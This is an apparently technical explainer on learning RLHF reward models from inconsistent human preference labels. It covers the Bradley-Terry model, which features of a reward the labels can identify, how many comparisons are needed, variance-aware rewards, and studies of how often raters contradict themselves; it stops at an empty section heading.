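# Learning reward models from inconsistent human preference labels: identifiability, noise and confidence sets

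## How comparisons become a reward model, and what it means to fit them

A reward model is a function that gives each output of an AI system a numerical score. Developers fit it to human judgments and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Each choice is a preference label. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022.

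People do not answer these questions consistently. Someone who prefers output A to output B in the morning may choose B in the afternoon, two people may disagree about the same pair, and a group may favour A over B, B over C and C over A. No score reproduces all such answers, and many fit them about equally well. Working out what the labels establish about a reward is a statistical problem, and many of the tools for it come from older work on chess tournaments and experimental psychology.

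*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, set out what became the standard recipe. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model, to imitate contractors' answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked several outputs from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the imitation-trained version. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the reward model's score, including its mistakes, was the only substitute for human judgment.

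Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of what is now a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels too. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models, though Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same problem because it assumes the same link between a hidden score and people's choices, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

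### Why developers ask for comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They used comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Each rater brings their own scale to scoring, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that raters need careful training before they share one, and that the scale can still vary substantially afterwards.

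A comparison yields a single bit, so it carries less information than a rating out of 100, which can take a hundred values. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) weighs this loss against the noise in each kind of answer. Across a variety of tasks, scores often had significantly more noise per answer than comparisons. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough, so whether they are the better choice depends on the task.

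Whether to collect comparisons or ratings also depends on whose inconsistency one wants to reduce. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had people judge machine translations either in pairs or on a five-point scale, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Raters agreed with their own earlier answers more when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but agreement between different raters was about the same for comparisons (0.24) and ratings (0.23). Adjusting the five-point scores for each person's own average and spread raised agreement between raters to 0.28. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, did find that different raters agreed more when comparing, with a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and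 0.62 for ratings. People also finished each page about six seconds faster when comparing.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers both one at a time and side by side. The researchers converted both sets of scores into preferences and found that the two sets disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. They attribute this to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two answers together. If that is right, a preference label depends partly on the question's format, and treating it as a reading of a fixed score in the person's head is risky.

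Some interfaces also record how strongly a person prefers one output, such as on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert describes the common practice of keeping only the winner. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 when the improvements diminished. A label that records only the winner doesn't directly show how much better it was, so the standard model estimates the difference from how often people choose the other output.

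### The Bradley-Terry model

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two outputs for it, and $r(x,y)$ the score of output $y$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person picks $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Read backwards, the gap is the log odds of the choice: if people pick $y_1$ 70% of the time, the gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

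Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it. Economists call the same equation the binary logit model of choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

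To fit the model, suppose there are $n$ labels. In the $i$-th, a person saw prompt $x_i$, preferred $y_{w,i}$ (the winner) and rejected $y_{l,i}$ (the loser). The log-likelihood of a reward $r$ is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer the person actually gave. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the $r$ that makes the sum as large as possible; training software usually minimises the average of the same terms with the sign reversed. Rewards enter only as differences, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. OpenAI's team settled the matter for InstructGPT by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. (Other features of a reward also leave the choice probabilities unchanged, and no quantity of comparisons will fix those either.)

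The simplest version is linear. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers describing the output, its features, and let $\eta$ be a list of weights of the same length, so that $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, the weighted sum of the features. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]\big).$$

This is logistic regression without an intercept. The inputs are the feature differences between the two outputs, and the outcome is the label. If the features were an answer's length and its number of factual errors, the weight on errors would be the change in log odds for each extra error. In a language model, the features come from the network itself. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model. In practice, training adjusts the network along with the weights.

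Contradictory answers help keep the estimated scores finite. If A beats B in every comparison, a larger gap between their scores always raises the likelihood, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite scores: however one divides the outputs into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other at least once. Labels that agreed perfectly with one strict ranking would fail this condition. The ranking would be clear, but the gaps would have no finite estimate without a penalty on large scores.

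### Thirty answers about three outputs

Suppose a researcher collects ten comparisons for each pair of three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. A beats B 7 to 3, B beats C 7 to 3, and C beats A 6 to 4. The ten comparisons for each pair could come from one person asked ten times or from ten people asked once each; the arithmetic is the same.

Write $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ for the scores, $c_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, $m_{ij}$ for the number of comparisons between them, and $p_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The log-likelihood is the sum of $c_{ij}\log p_{ij} + c_{ji}\log p_{ji}$ over the three pairs. Setting its derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

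$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij} \quad \text{for each output } i.$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that $i$ won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model, so fitting makes the two equal. A won 11 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 9. We fix $s_B$ at 0. The totals for A and C are equally far from 10, on opposite sides, so $s_C = -s_A$. The equation for A is then $10\,\sigma(s_A) + 10\,\sigma(2s_A) = 11$, which gives $s_A \approx 0.13$.

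| Pair | Result | Observed share for the first | Fitted reward gap | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 to 3 | 70% | 0.13 | 53% |
| B against C | 7 to 3 | 70% | 0.13 | 53% |
| A against C | 4 to 6 | 40% | 0.27 | 57% |

The fitted scores are about 0.13, 0 and −0.13, and each share they predict differs from the observed share by 17 percentage points. Their log-likelihood is −20.66, barely better than the −20.79 for a reward that rates all three outputs equally.

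*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training intuitively as adjusting the reward model's predicted probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. This is possible only if some set of scores produces those win rates. Here there are three win rates to match, but three scores have only two independent gaps. If A scores about 0.85 above B, and B about 0.85 above C, then A scores 1.69 above C, and the model predicts that people pick A over C 84% of the time. They did so 40% of the time. No choice of scores can match all three win rates, and a bigger network wouldn't help, because the constraint comes from giving each output a single score and passing the difference through the logistic function.

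The fitted scores depend on the data only through the win totals, a property that Hamilton and colleagues use to derive the model. Suppose A and B had tied 5 to 5, B and C had tied 5 to 5, and A had beaten C 6 to 4. The totals are again 11, 10 and 9, so the fitted scores are identical, but these data contain no cycle and the model describes them fairly well. No one could tell from the finished reward model alone which of the two sets of answers produced it.

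### Three meanings of "consistent with the data"

Whether the fitted reward is consistent with the thirty answers depends on the definition of consistency. Under the strictest one, the reward must rank every labelled pair as the label does. Christiano and colleagues use this kind of definition when they call preferences "generated by" a reward: the person prefers a clip whenever its total reward is higher. Their simulated labeller met this definition because it answered from the task's true reward. A person who answers the same question two ways does not meet it, because one label requires $r(A) > r(B)$ and the other requires $r(B) > r(A)$. In the example, even the ranking that matches the most labels, A over B over C, contradicts 12 of the 30. Replacing each set of ten answers with its majority still leaves no consistent ranking, because the majorities form a cycle.

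Real data can hide such failures. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 comparisons for four outputs and 36 for nine. Pairs taken from a single ranking can never form a cycle, even if the labeler's answers would have formed one had each pair been judged separately. And if a dataset contains each pair only once, a large network may be able to match every label by memorising the data. Training is usually limited to a single pass over the data to prevent this overfitting. The inconsistency shows up when several people answer the same question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

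The reward can instead be required to reproduce the choice probabilities. Someone who picks A over B 70% of the time has contradicted themselves, but under the Bradley-Terry model a reward gap of 0.85 between A and B gives that probability. If they also picked B over C 70% of the time and A over C 84% of the time, one reward function would fit all three rates while still disagreeing with many individual labels. Even the true reward would predict only 70% of the answers about A and B, so a reward model's accuracy on single labels is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a corresponding distinction between methods, in which the Bradley-Terry model accommodates an unreliable labeler and more direct ways of recovering a reward suit a reliable one.

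But we can't observe choice probabilities directly. The share of ten answers that favor one option estimates the probability, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true probability is near one half. We can check a weaker condition, that a statistical test does not reject the reward. The test rejects a reward if data that fit it as badly as the observed labels would be too unusual under the reward's probabilities. Passing is modest evidence when labels are few, because a badly wrong reward may pass too.

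By the strictest standard, every reward is inconsistent with the thirty answers. No reward reproduces the observed shares either, but those shares are only estimates of the underlying probabilities, so the mismatch could be due to chance. Once the fit has matched the win totals, each miss is the average of the three pairs' sampling errors, taken around the cycle, and that average has a standard error of about 9 points. A miss of 17 is nearly twice as large, which is uncommon, but a test at the usual 5% level would not reject the model. The noise may also have a different shape from the one the logistic function assumes. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance of a random answer, reasoning that people keep making some errors however large the gap in scores is. Or there may be no single score to find, because people judge A against B on accuracy and C against A on tone, or because the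 answers come from people who want different things. When people want different things, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns, pooling their labels does not recover a neutral human preference, and the result depends on whose answers went in and how the method combined them. The fitted scores are 0.13, 0 and −0.13 whichever explanation is right.

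## Which features of a reward the labels can reveal

Collecting ten thousand comparisons for each pair among A, B and C, instead of ten, would cut the standard error on each share to about half a percentage point, but the scores would still not be fully determined.

Suppose that labels are unlimited and the noise model is correct, so that a researcher knows the exact probability of every answer. The compatible reward set contains all the rewards that imply exactly those probabilities. A feature of the reward is identifiable if it has the same value for every reward in this set; otherwise, the labels cannot determine it.

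### What comparisons leave free

Bradley-Terry probabilities leave one constant free for each prompt. To see why, take two rewards $r$ and $r'$ that imply the same probabilities for every pair of outputs to a prompt $x$. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities mean equal reward gaps:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Rearranging gives $r'(x,y_1) - r(x,y_1) = r'(x,y_2) - r(x,y_2)$. The two rewards differ by the same amount on every output, so the difference depends only on the prompt:

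$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x).$$

Any function $b$ of the prompt is equally consistent with the labels. A reward model might give the best answer to a medical question a score of 2 and the best answer to a riddle a score of 5, but nobody compared the two, so the labels provide no evidence that the riddle got the better answer. A trained network will still produce some value of $b$ for every prompt, determined by the network's design and training.

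The same freedom appears within a prompt when the comparisons don't link all the outputs. Suppose people compare only A with B, and C with D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the gap within each pair unchanged. Comparing B with C as well removes this freedom, because A's lead over D is the sum of A's lead over B, B's over C, and C's over D. In general, each group of outputs that no chain of comparisons links to the rest has its own free constant.

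Noiseless labels, from a person who always picks the output with the higher score, reveal much less about the reward. They give only the order of the scores, so any change to the scores that preserves this order also fits the labels, and the change can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the ranking A over B over C, and so do scores of 100, 1 and 0. Chains of comparisons also reveal less. If A and C both always beat B, a chain links A to C, but these labels don't show which of the two scores higher.

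The labels cannot separate the noise temperature from the scale of the reward. Suppose the choice probability is $\sigma(\beta[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)])$, where a larger $\beta$ (the inverse of the temperature) means fewer mistakes. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a careful judge whose scores differ slightly can produce the same pattern of labels as a careless judge whose scores differ widely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly omits the temperature for this reason. Setting $\beta = 1$, as the usual Bradley-Terry formula does, just chooses a unit for the reward. Even when $\beta$ is unknown, the labels determine the ratios between reward gaps, such as whether A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C.

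The labels may also be insufficient to determine the weights of a linear reward. If a nonzero weight vector $v$ satisfies $v^\top[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)] = 0$ for every pair that people compared, adding $v$ to the reward's weights does not change the difference in reward within any of those pairs. For example, if the number of citations always rose in proportion to an answer's length, we could not use the labels to separate the effect of length on the reward from the effect of citations.

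### When the freedom is harmless

Whether any of this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the condition exactly. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a reward $r$ would produce, here the choice probabilities, and let $g(r)$ be the decision someone would take on the strength of $r$. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the ambiguity is harmless when

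$$f(r) = f(r^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r) = g(r^*),$$

that is, when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same decision. The same gap in knowledge can therefore be harmless for one purpose and serious for another.

| Decision | Constant free for each prompt | One common scale unknown | Only the order known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several answers to one prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
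| Choose between a safe answer and a gamble on a better or worse one | Harmless | Harmless | Matters |
| Train a model on the reward, with a penalty for drifting | Harmless | Matters | Matters |
| Release an answer only if it scores above 2 | Matters | Matters | Matters |

The training row covers the recipe used for InstructGPT. Adding $b(x)$ to the reward raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the model does, so the best model stays the same. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so an unknown scale changes the result, though developers can compensate by adjusting that weight.

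Decisions that compare reward scores across prompts are risky because the labels don't determine how those scores compare. A company makes this kind of comparison when it sends its lowest-scoring answers to human reviewers.

### What mistakes reveal about the size of a gap

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about a reward than one who makes none. Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gaps are 0.41 and 4.60, so B's lead over C is about eleven times A's lead over B. A perfectly reliable judge would pick A over B and B over C every time, whether or not the two gaps were equal. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones.

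This works only because the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap. If someone picks the worse output 10% of the time, however much worse it is, their labels reveal only the order of the outputs. The estimated gaps also depend on the shape of the noise. If it follows a bell curve instead of the logistic function, the same 60% and 99% give gaps of 0.25 and 2.33, and the ratio falls from eleven to nine. Even unlimited labels would not reduce the error from choosing the wrong curve.

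*Human irrationality* (2021) argues more broadly that the way people depart from rational choice carries extra information about their reward, provided it is modelled correctly. It also argues that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

Uncertainty about the facts can do similar work even when the person choosing makes no mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study someone who makes yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient is having one, given the test results. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Treating has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$, and not treating has an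 expected cost of $q(1-c)$. Treating is the better choice when

$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q \ge c.$$

The doctor's values therefore appear as a threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of 20% and sends patients home at 19% has a $c$ of about 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Decisions on cases near the threshold locate it quickly. Estimating $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes at most $\log(2/\delta)/(p_c\,\epsilon)$ decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases close to the threshold are. For example, 74 decisions are enough for a precision of 0.05 with 95% probability if patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

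But if the tests always gave a definite answer, $q$ would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then treat the sick and send home the healthy, whatever their values, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could estimate $c$. Choices reveal a trade-off between two outcomes only when someone has to risk one for the sake of the other. The doctor in this model chooses by a fixed rule, so the information about $c$ comes from differences in risk between decisions.

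### Rewards added up over many steps

Christiano and colleagues scored a video clip by adding up the rewards for its steps. Training uses the reward for each step, so labels that compare these sums have to determine the individual rewards.

Skalse and colleagues analyse this in a standard model of sequential tasks. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives reward $R(s,a,s')$. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. People compare trajectories, which are sequences of these steps, and their labels have Bradley-Terry noise of known temperature.

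If people can compare fragments of any length, the labels fix the reward of every step that can occur, with no free constant. That is because one of the permitted comparisons sets a single step against an empty fragment, whose sum is 0 by definition. If people compare only complete trajectories from a starting state, another freedom appears, which goes by the name of potential shaping. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward to

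$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step along a trajectory adds a term for the state it enters, and the next step subtracts that term, so the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states, every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. The rewards for individual steps may be very different, with rewards for progress that the original lacked, but the optimal policy is the same under both rewards in any environment.

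The labels also give no information about the reward for steps that the agent cannot reach. This too is harmless until someone uses the reward in an environment where the agent can reach them. Learning from demonstrations can be worse. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a broad class of demonstration data, the learned reward can be practically unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

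Noiseless comparisons of trajectories do not determine the reward's scale, and in some environments almost any order-preserving change to the step rewards also leaves the comparisons unchanged. An example from Knox and colleagues shows how this can lead to a wrong decision. An agent chooses between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky one, which is equally likely to win $w$ or lose 10. For any positive $w$, people who compare the three outcomes without error prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. Both $w = 11$ and $w = 9$ therefore fit all the labels, but the risky action is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the better action depends on which value is correct.

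Bradley-Terry noise solves the problem in theory. With a temperature of 1, people comparing the win with the safe outcome would mistakenly choose the safe one about 17 times in a million if $w = 11$, and about 123 times in a million if $w = 9$. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers to the same question. Asking people directly whether they would take the gamble would be far easier. Skalse and colleagues find that even without noise, preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the reward up to its scale, potential shaping and unreachable steps.

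The gamble is one of three cases in which Knox and colleagues prove that the summed-reward model can fail. They require only a reward with the same optimal policies (best ways of acting) as the true reward, which is a looser standard than full identifiability.

Another failure arises in tasks that can end early. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty into a bonus of 1 point, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. When people compare segments of equal length, the addition raises both sums equally and changes no choice probability, with or without noise. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing segments of different lengths, so their results are consistent with this example. A developer who collects segments of equal length gets a weaker guarantee, and Knox and colleagues report that this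 failure arose dramatically in their experiments.

When each segment is a single step, its score doesn't involve the discount factor $\gamma$, so the labels cannot show how much the person cares about the future. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications use single-step segments. If a conversation ends after one answer, there is no future to discount. But the discount factor matters when a developer uses a reward learned from single answers to train a system over many turns.

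As a remedy, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In the gamble, such a person prefers the risky action whenever $w$ exceeds 10, even if they see it lose. Their labels change when the best action changes, and Knox and colleagues prove that this model always recovers the optimal policies, even from noiseless labels. Regret also predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in a delivery game they built to test it. However, people must be able to recognise good actions when they see them. The guarantee is plausible in tasks where people already know the best action, but developers have the least need of a learned reward in those tasks.

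### How many comparisons it takes

Knowing that enough comparisons would fix a reward is of limited use if "enough" is out of reach. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, count the questions needed. Their tasks have $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, with a separate reward for each state and action at each step, so there are $HSA$ unknown numbers. They define the compatible reward set as every reward $r$ for which

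$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = g\big(u_r(\tau) - u_r(\tau')\big) \quad \text{for all pairs of trajectories } \tau, \tau'.$$

Here $u_r(\tau)$ is the sum of rewards along $\tau$, and $g$ is the noise model, which is the logistic function for Bradley-Terry labels and a step function for noiseless labels. The goal is to choose questions whose answers narrow the possible rewards to this set, so that asking all the remaining questions would not narrow them further.

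With noiseless labels, a researcher who fixes the questions in advance may need at least $HSA(SA-1)/2$ of them, one for each pair of state-action combinations at each step. Choosing each question based on earlier answers reduces the lower bound to the order of $HSA\log_2(SA)$, because the task becomes sorting, and if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, there is no need to compare $x$ and $z$. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 500 unknown rewards. The first formula gives 12,250 comparisons and the second gives about 2,800, up to a constant factor.

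Stopping before every necessary question has been answered can leave a large error. Drago and colleagues measure error as the distance between the true compatible set and the set that the answers leave, taken at the worst-matched reward in either set. If every question in a set is necessary and one is dropped, then for some task the error reaches $R_{\max}$, the largest reward allowed, so it can grow without limit as the range of rewards grows. This happens because the missing answer leaves two opposite orderings possible, and the entire reward may depend on that pair. This is a worst case, and they don't claim that a typical task is so fragile. But it means there is no general guarantee that a reward learned from almost all the necessary comparisons will be close to correct, even if the answers are noiseless.

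With Bradley-Terry labels, by contrast, the compatible set has one free constant for each of the $H$ steps. If people could state their exact choice probabilities, $H(SA-1)$ questions, or 490 in the example, would determine the reward up to these constants, because each probability gives the exact size of a reward gap and the gaps form a chain. In practice each answer is a single choice, so the researcher has to estimate each probability by repeating the question. With $n$ answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the choice probability. A question that people answer 99% to 1% therefore needs about 25 times as many repetitions as an evenly split one for the same precision.

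The most efficient questions are therefore close calls. Ideally, one would sort the state-action combinations by reward and compare each with its neighbour, forming a chain, but that requires knowing the ranking beforehand. Drago and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the pairs and discards those that are unlikely to belong to a good chain. They see the greater informativeness of close calls as a possible drawback of the Bradley-Terry model, since one would expect people to reveal more when they have a clear preference. The advice to ask about close calls depends on the assumption that people's answers to them follow the logistic curve.

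All these counts assume that the reward is a sum over steps. If each trajectory could have any score, independent of the others, the researcher would have to include every trajectory in at least one comparison, and the example has $50^{10}$ of them, or nearly $10^{17}$. The same problem arises with language models, because people can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible complete answers. The scores of the rest depend on assumptions about how scores vary with an answer's features.

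### Variation hidden behind an average

The models so far give each output one score. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. In the Bradley-Terry model this means a gap of zero, whether every rater is indifferent or half of them love the answer that the other half hate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a Gaussian reward model to keep these cases apart. Each output has an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is large if people's opinions of it vary widely. The probability of preferring $y_1$ is then

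$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Comparisons alone can't separate $r$ from $s$, because multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by ten leaves the preference rates unchanged. A preference rate of 70% fits a gap of 0.74 in $r$ with standard deviations of 1, and it also fits a gap of 7.4 with standard deviations of 10. For a single pair of outputs, the labels give only one probability, which can't determine four numbers (an $r$ and an $s$ for each output). Fang and colleagues prove that even a complete set of comparisons determines $r$ and $s$ only up to a shift in $r$ and a joint rescaling of both. Since people compare answers only within a prompt, the rescaling can differ between prompts, so a larger $s$ on one prompt than on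 another need not mean that people disagree more there.

The repair is to ask about outputs singly. Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels for an output, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. One can think of them as "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The model implies $r - \tau_k = s\,z_k$ for both thresholds, which makes two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

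$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $r = 1$. An answer that 69% find acceptable and 50% find good has $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 2$ and $r = 1$. The two answers have the same average, but opinions of the second vary twice as much. Comparing them directly would produce an even split and would not reveal this difference. Anchors also fix the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt, because they place every output on one common scale.

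But that scale has to mean the same thing to every rater, and one reason for preferring comparisons was that raters use scales differently. In the experiments, Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. These automatic scorers give each output one fixed score, so the model had to use similar answers to infer how often a given answer exceeds a threshold. The method recovered both quantities in simulations, where the true values were known, and it outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which raters disagreed. The gains on real data are evidence of a better reward model, but they don't establish that $s$ measures human disagreement.

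### Separating values from errors

Every result above assumes some model of how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what can be inferred without such a model. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, with whatever biases and mistakes that involves. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

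Preference labels alone cannot show whether people tend to choose the output they like more or the one they like less. If people pick A over B 70% of the time, the labels fit a score 0.85 higher for A under Bradley-Terry noise, but they fit a score 0.85 higher for B equally well if people tend to choose the output they like less. Reversing the sign of every score and replacing $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(-z)$ leaves every probability unchanged.

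*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post that presents the argument informally, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. The machine may value the first button and be coerced by the switch, it may value the second and be freed by the switch, or the switch may change what it values. Even complete knowledge of the machine's program doesn't favour any of these descriptions.

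Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not reveal a person's values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that a person values doing exactly what they do and pursues this perfectly. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that it fails in some contrived languages. They conclude that learning someone's values requires assumptions about values or rationality that observation cannot supply.

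Modest assumptions may be enough, however. Laidlaw and Russell extend their analysis to doctors who decide badly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores every other test, but uses those two readings as well as possible. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's risk from the two readings alone. As with a perfect doctor, the risk at which the doctor begins to treat reveals $c$, and under mild technical conditions the observer needs no more decisions to find it. If the observer doesn't know which tests the doctor ignores, recovering $c$ is still possible but requires a further condition and more decisions, whose number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

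Assuming that the doctor's errors take a particular form can be enough to identify $c$, but assuming only that they are small is not. A doctor who treats at a 20% risk may be correctly applying a $c$ of 0.20 or making a small error with a $c$ of 0.22, and no amount of data will distinguish the two.

If we assume that people pick the output they prefer more often than not, their comparisons rule out the reversed reward and determine the order of any two outputs they have compared. Inferring the size of the gap in reward between outputs requires a stronger assumption about the noise. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that no preference label can confirm even the weaker assumption. A researcher can check that people choose the correct answer to a sum more often than a wrong one, but has to assume that they are as reliable when choosing what they prefer.

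## How inconsistent human labels are, and why

A researcher can measure part of a person's unreliability by asking the same question twice, even without knowing the right answer. Few preference datasets include such repeats, because each one costs as much as a label on a new pair. Disagreement between people is easier to find but harder to interpret, because they may want different things or one of them may have made a mistake.

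### The same person, asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few recent tests of whether people make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

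To turn this into a flip rate, suppose that a person has a fixed preference on every pair and that each label reverses it with probability $f$, independently each time. Two labels agree if neither is reversed or both are, so

$$\text{agreement} = (1-f)^2 + f^2.$$

Agreement of 68% gives $f = 0.2$, so people who contradict themselves on about a third of pairs may be misreporting their preference in only a fifth of their labels. The true rate could be lower, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as disagreement. With ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but it is in the direction the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

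People are also poor at noticing that a recorded choice isn't theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. For four of each person's choices, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had picked. Participants raised no objection in 91% of these 200 swaps, which suggests that asking people for reasons is a weak check on their labels. The study doesn't give a flip rate, because participants never chose again and some of their justifications drew on the answer they had originally picked.

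### Scoring nearly the same thing twice

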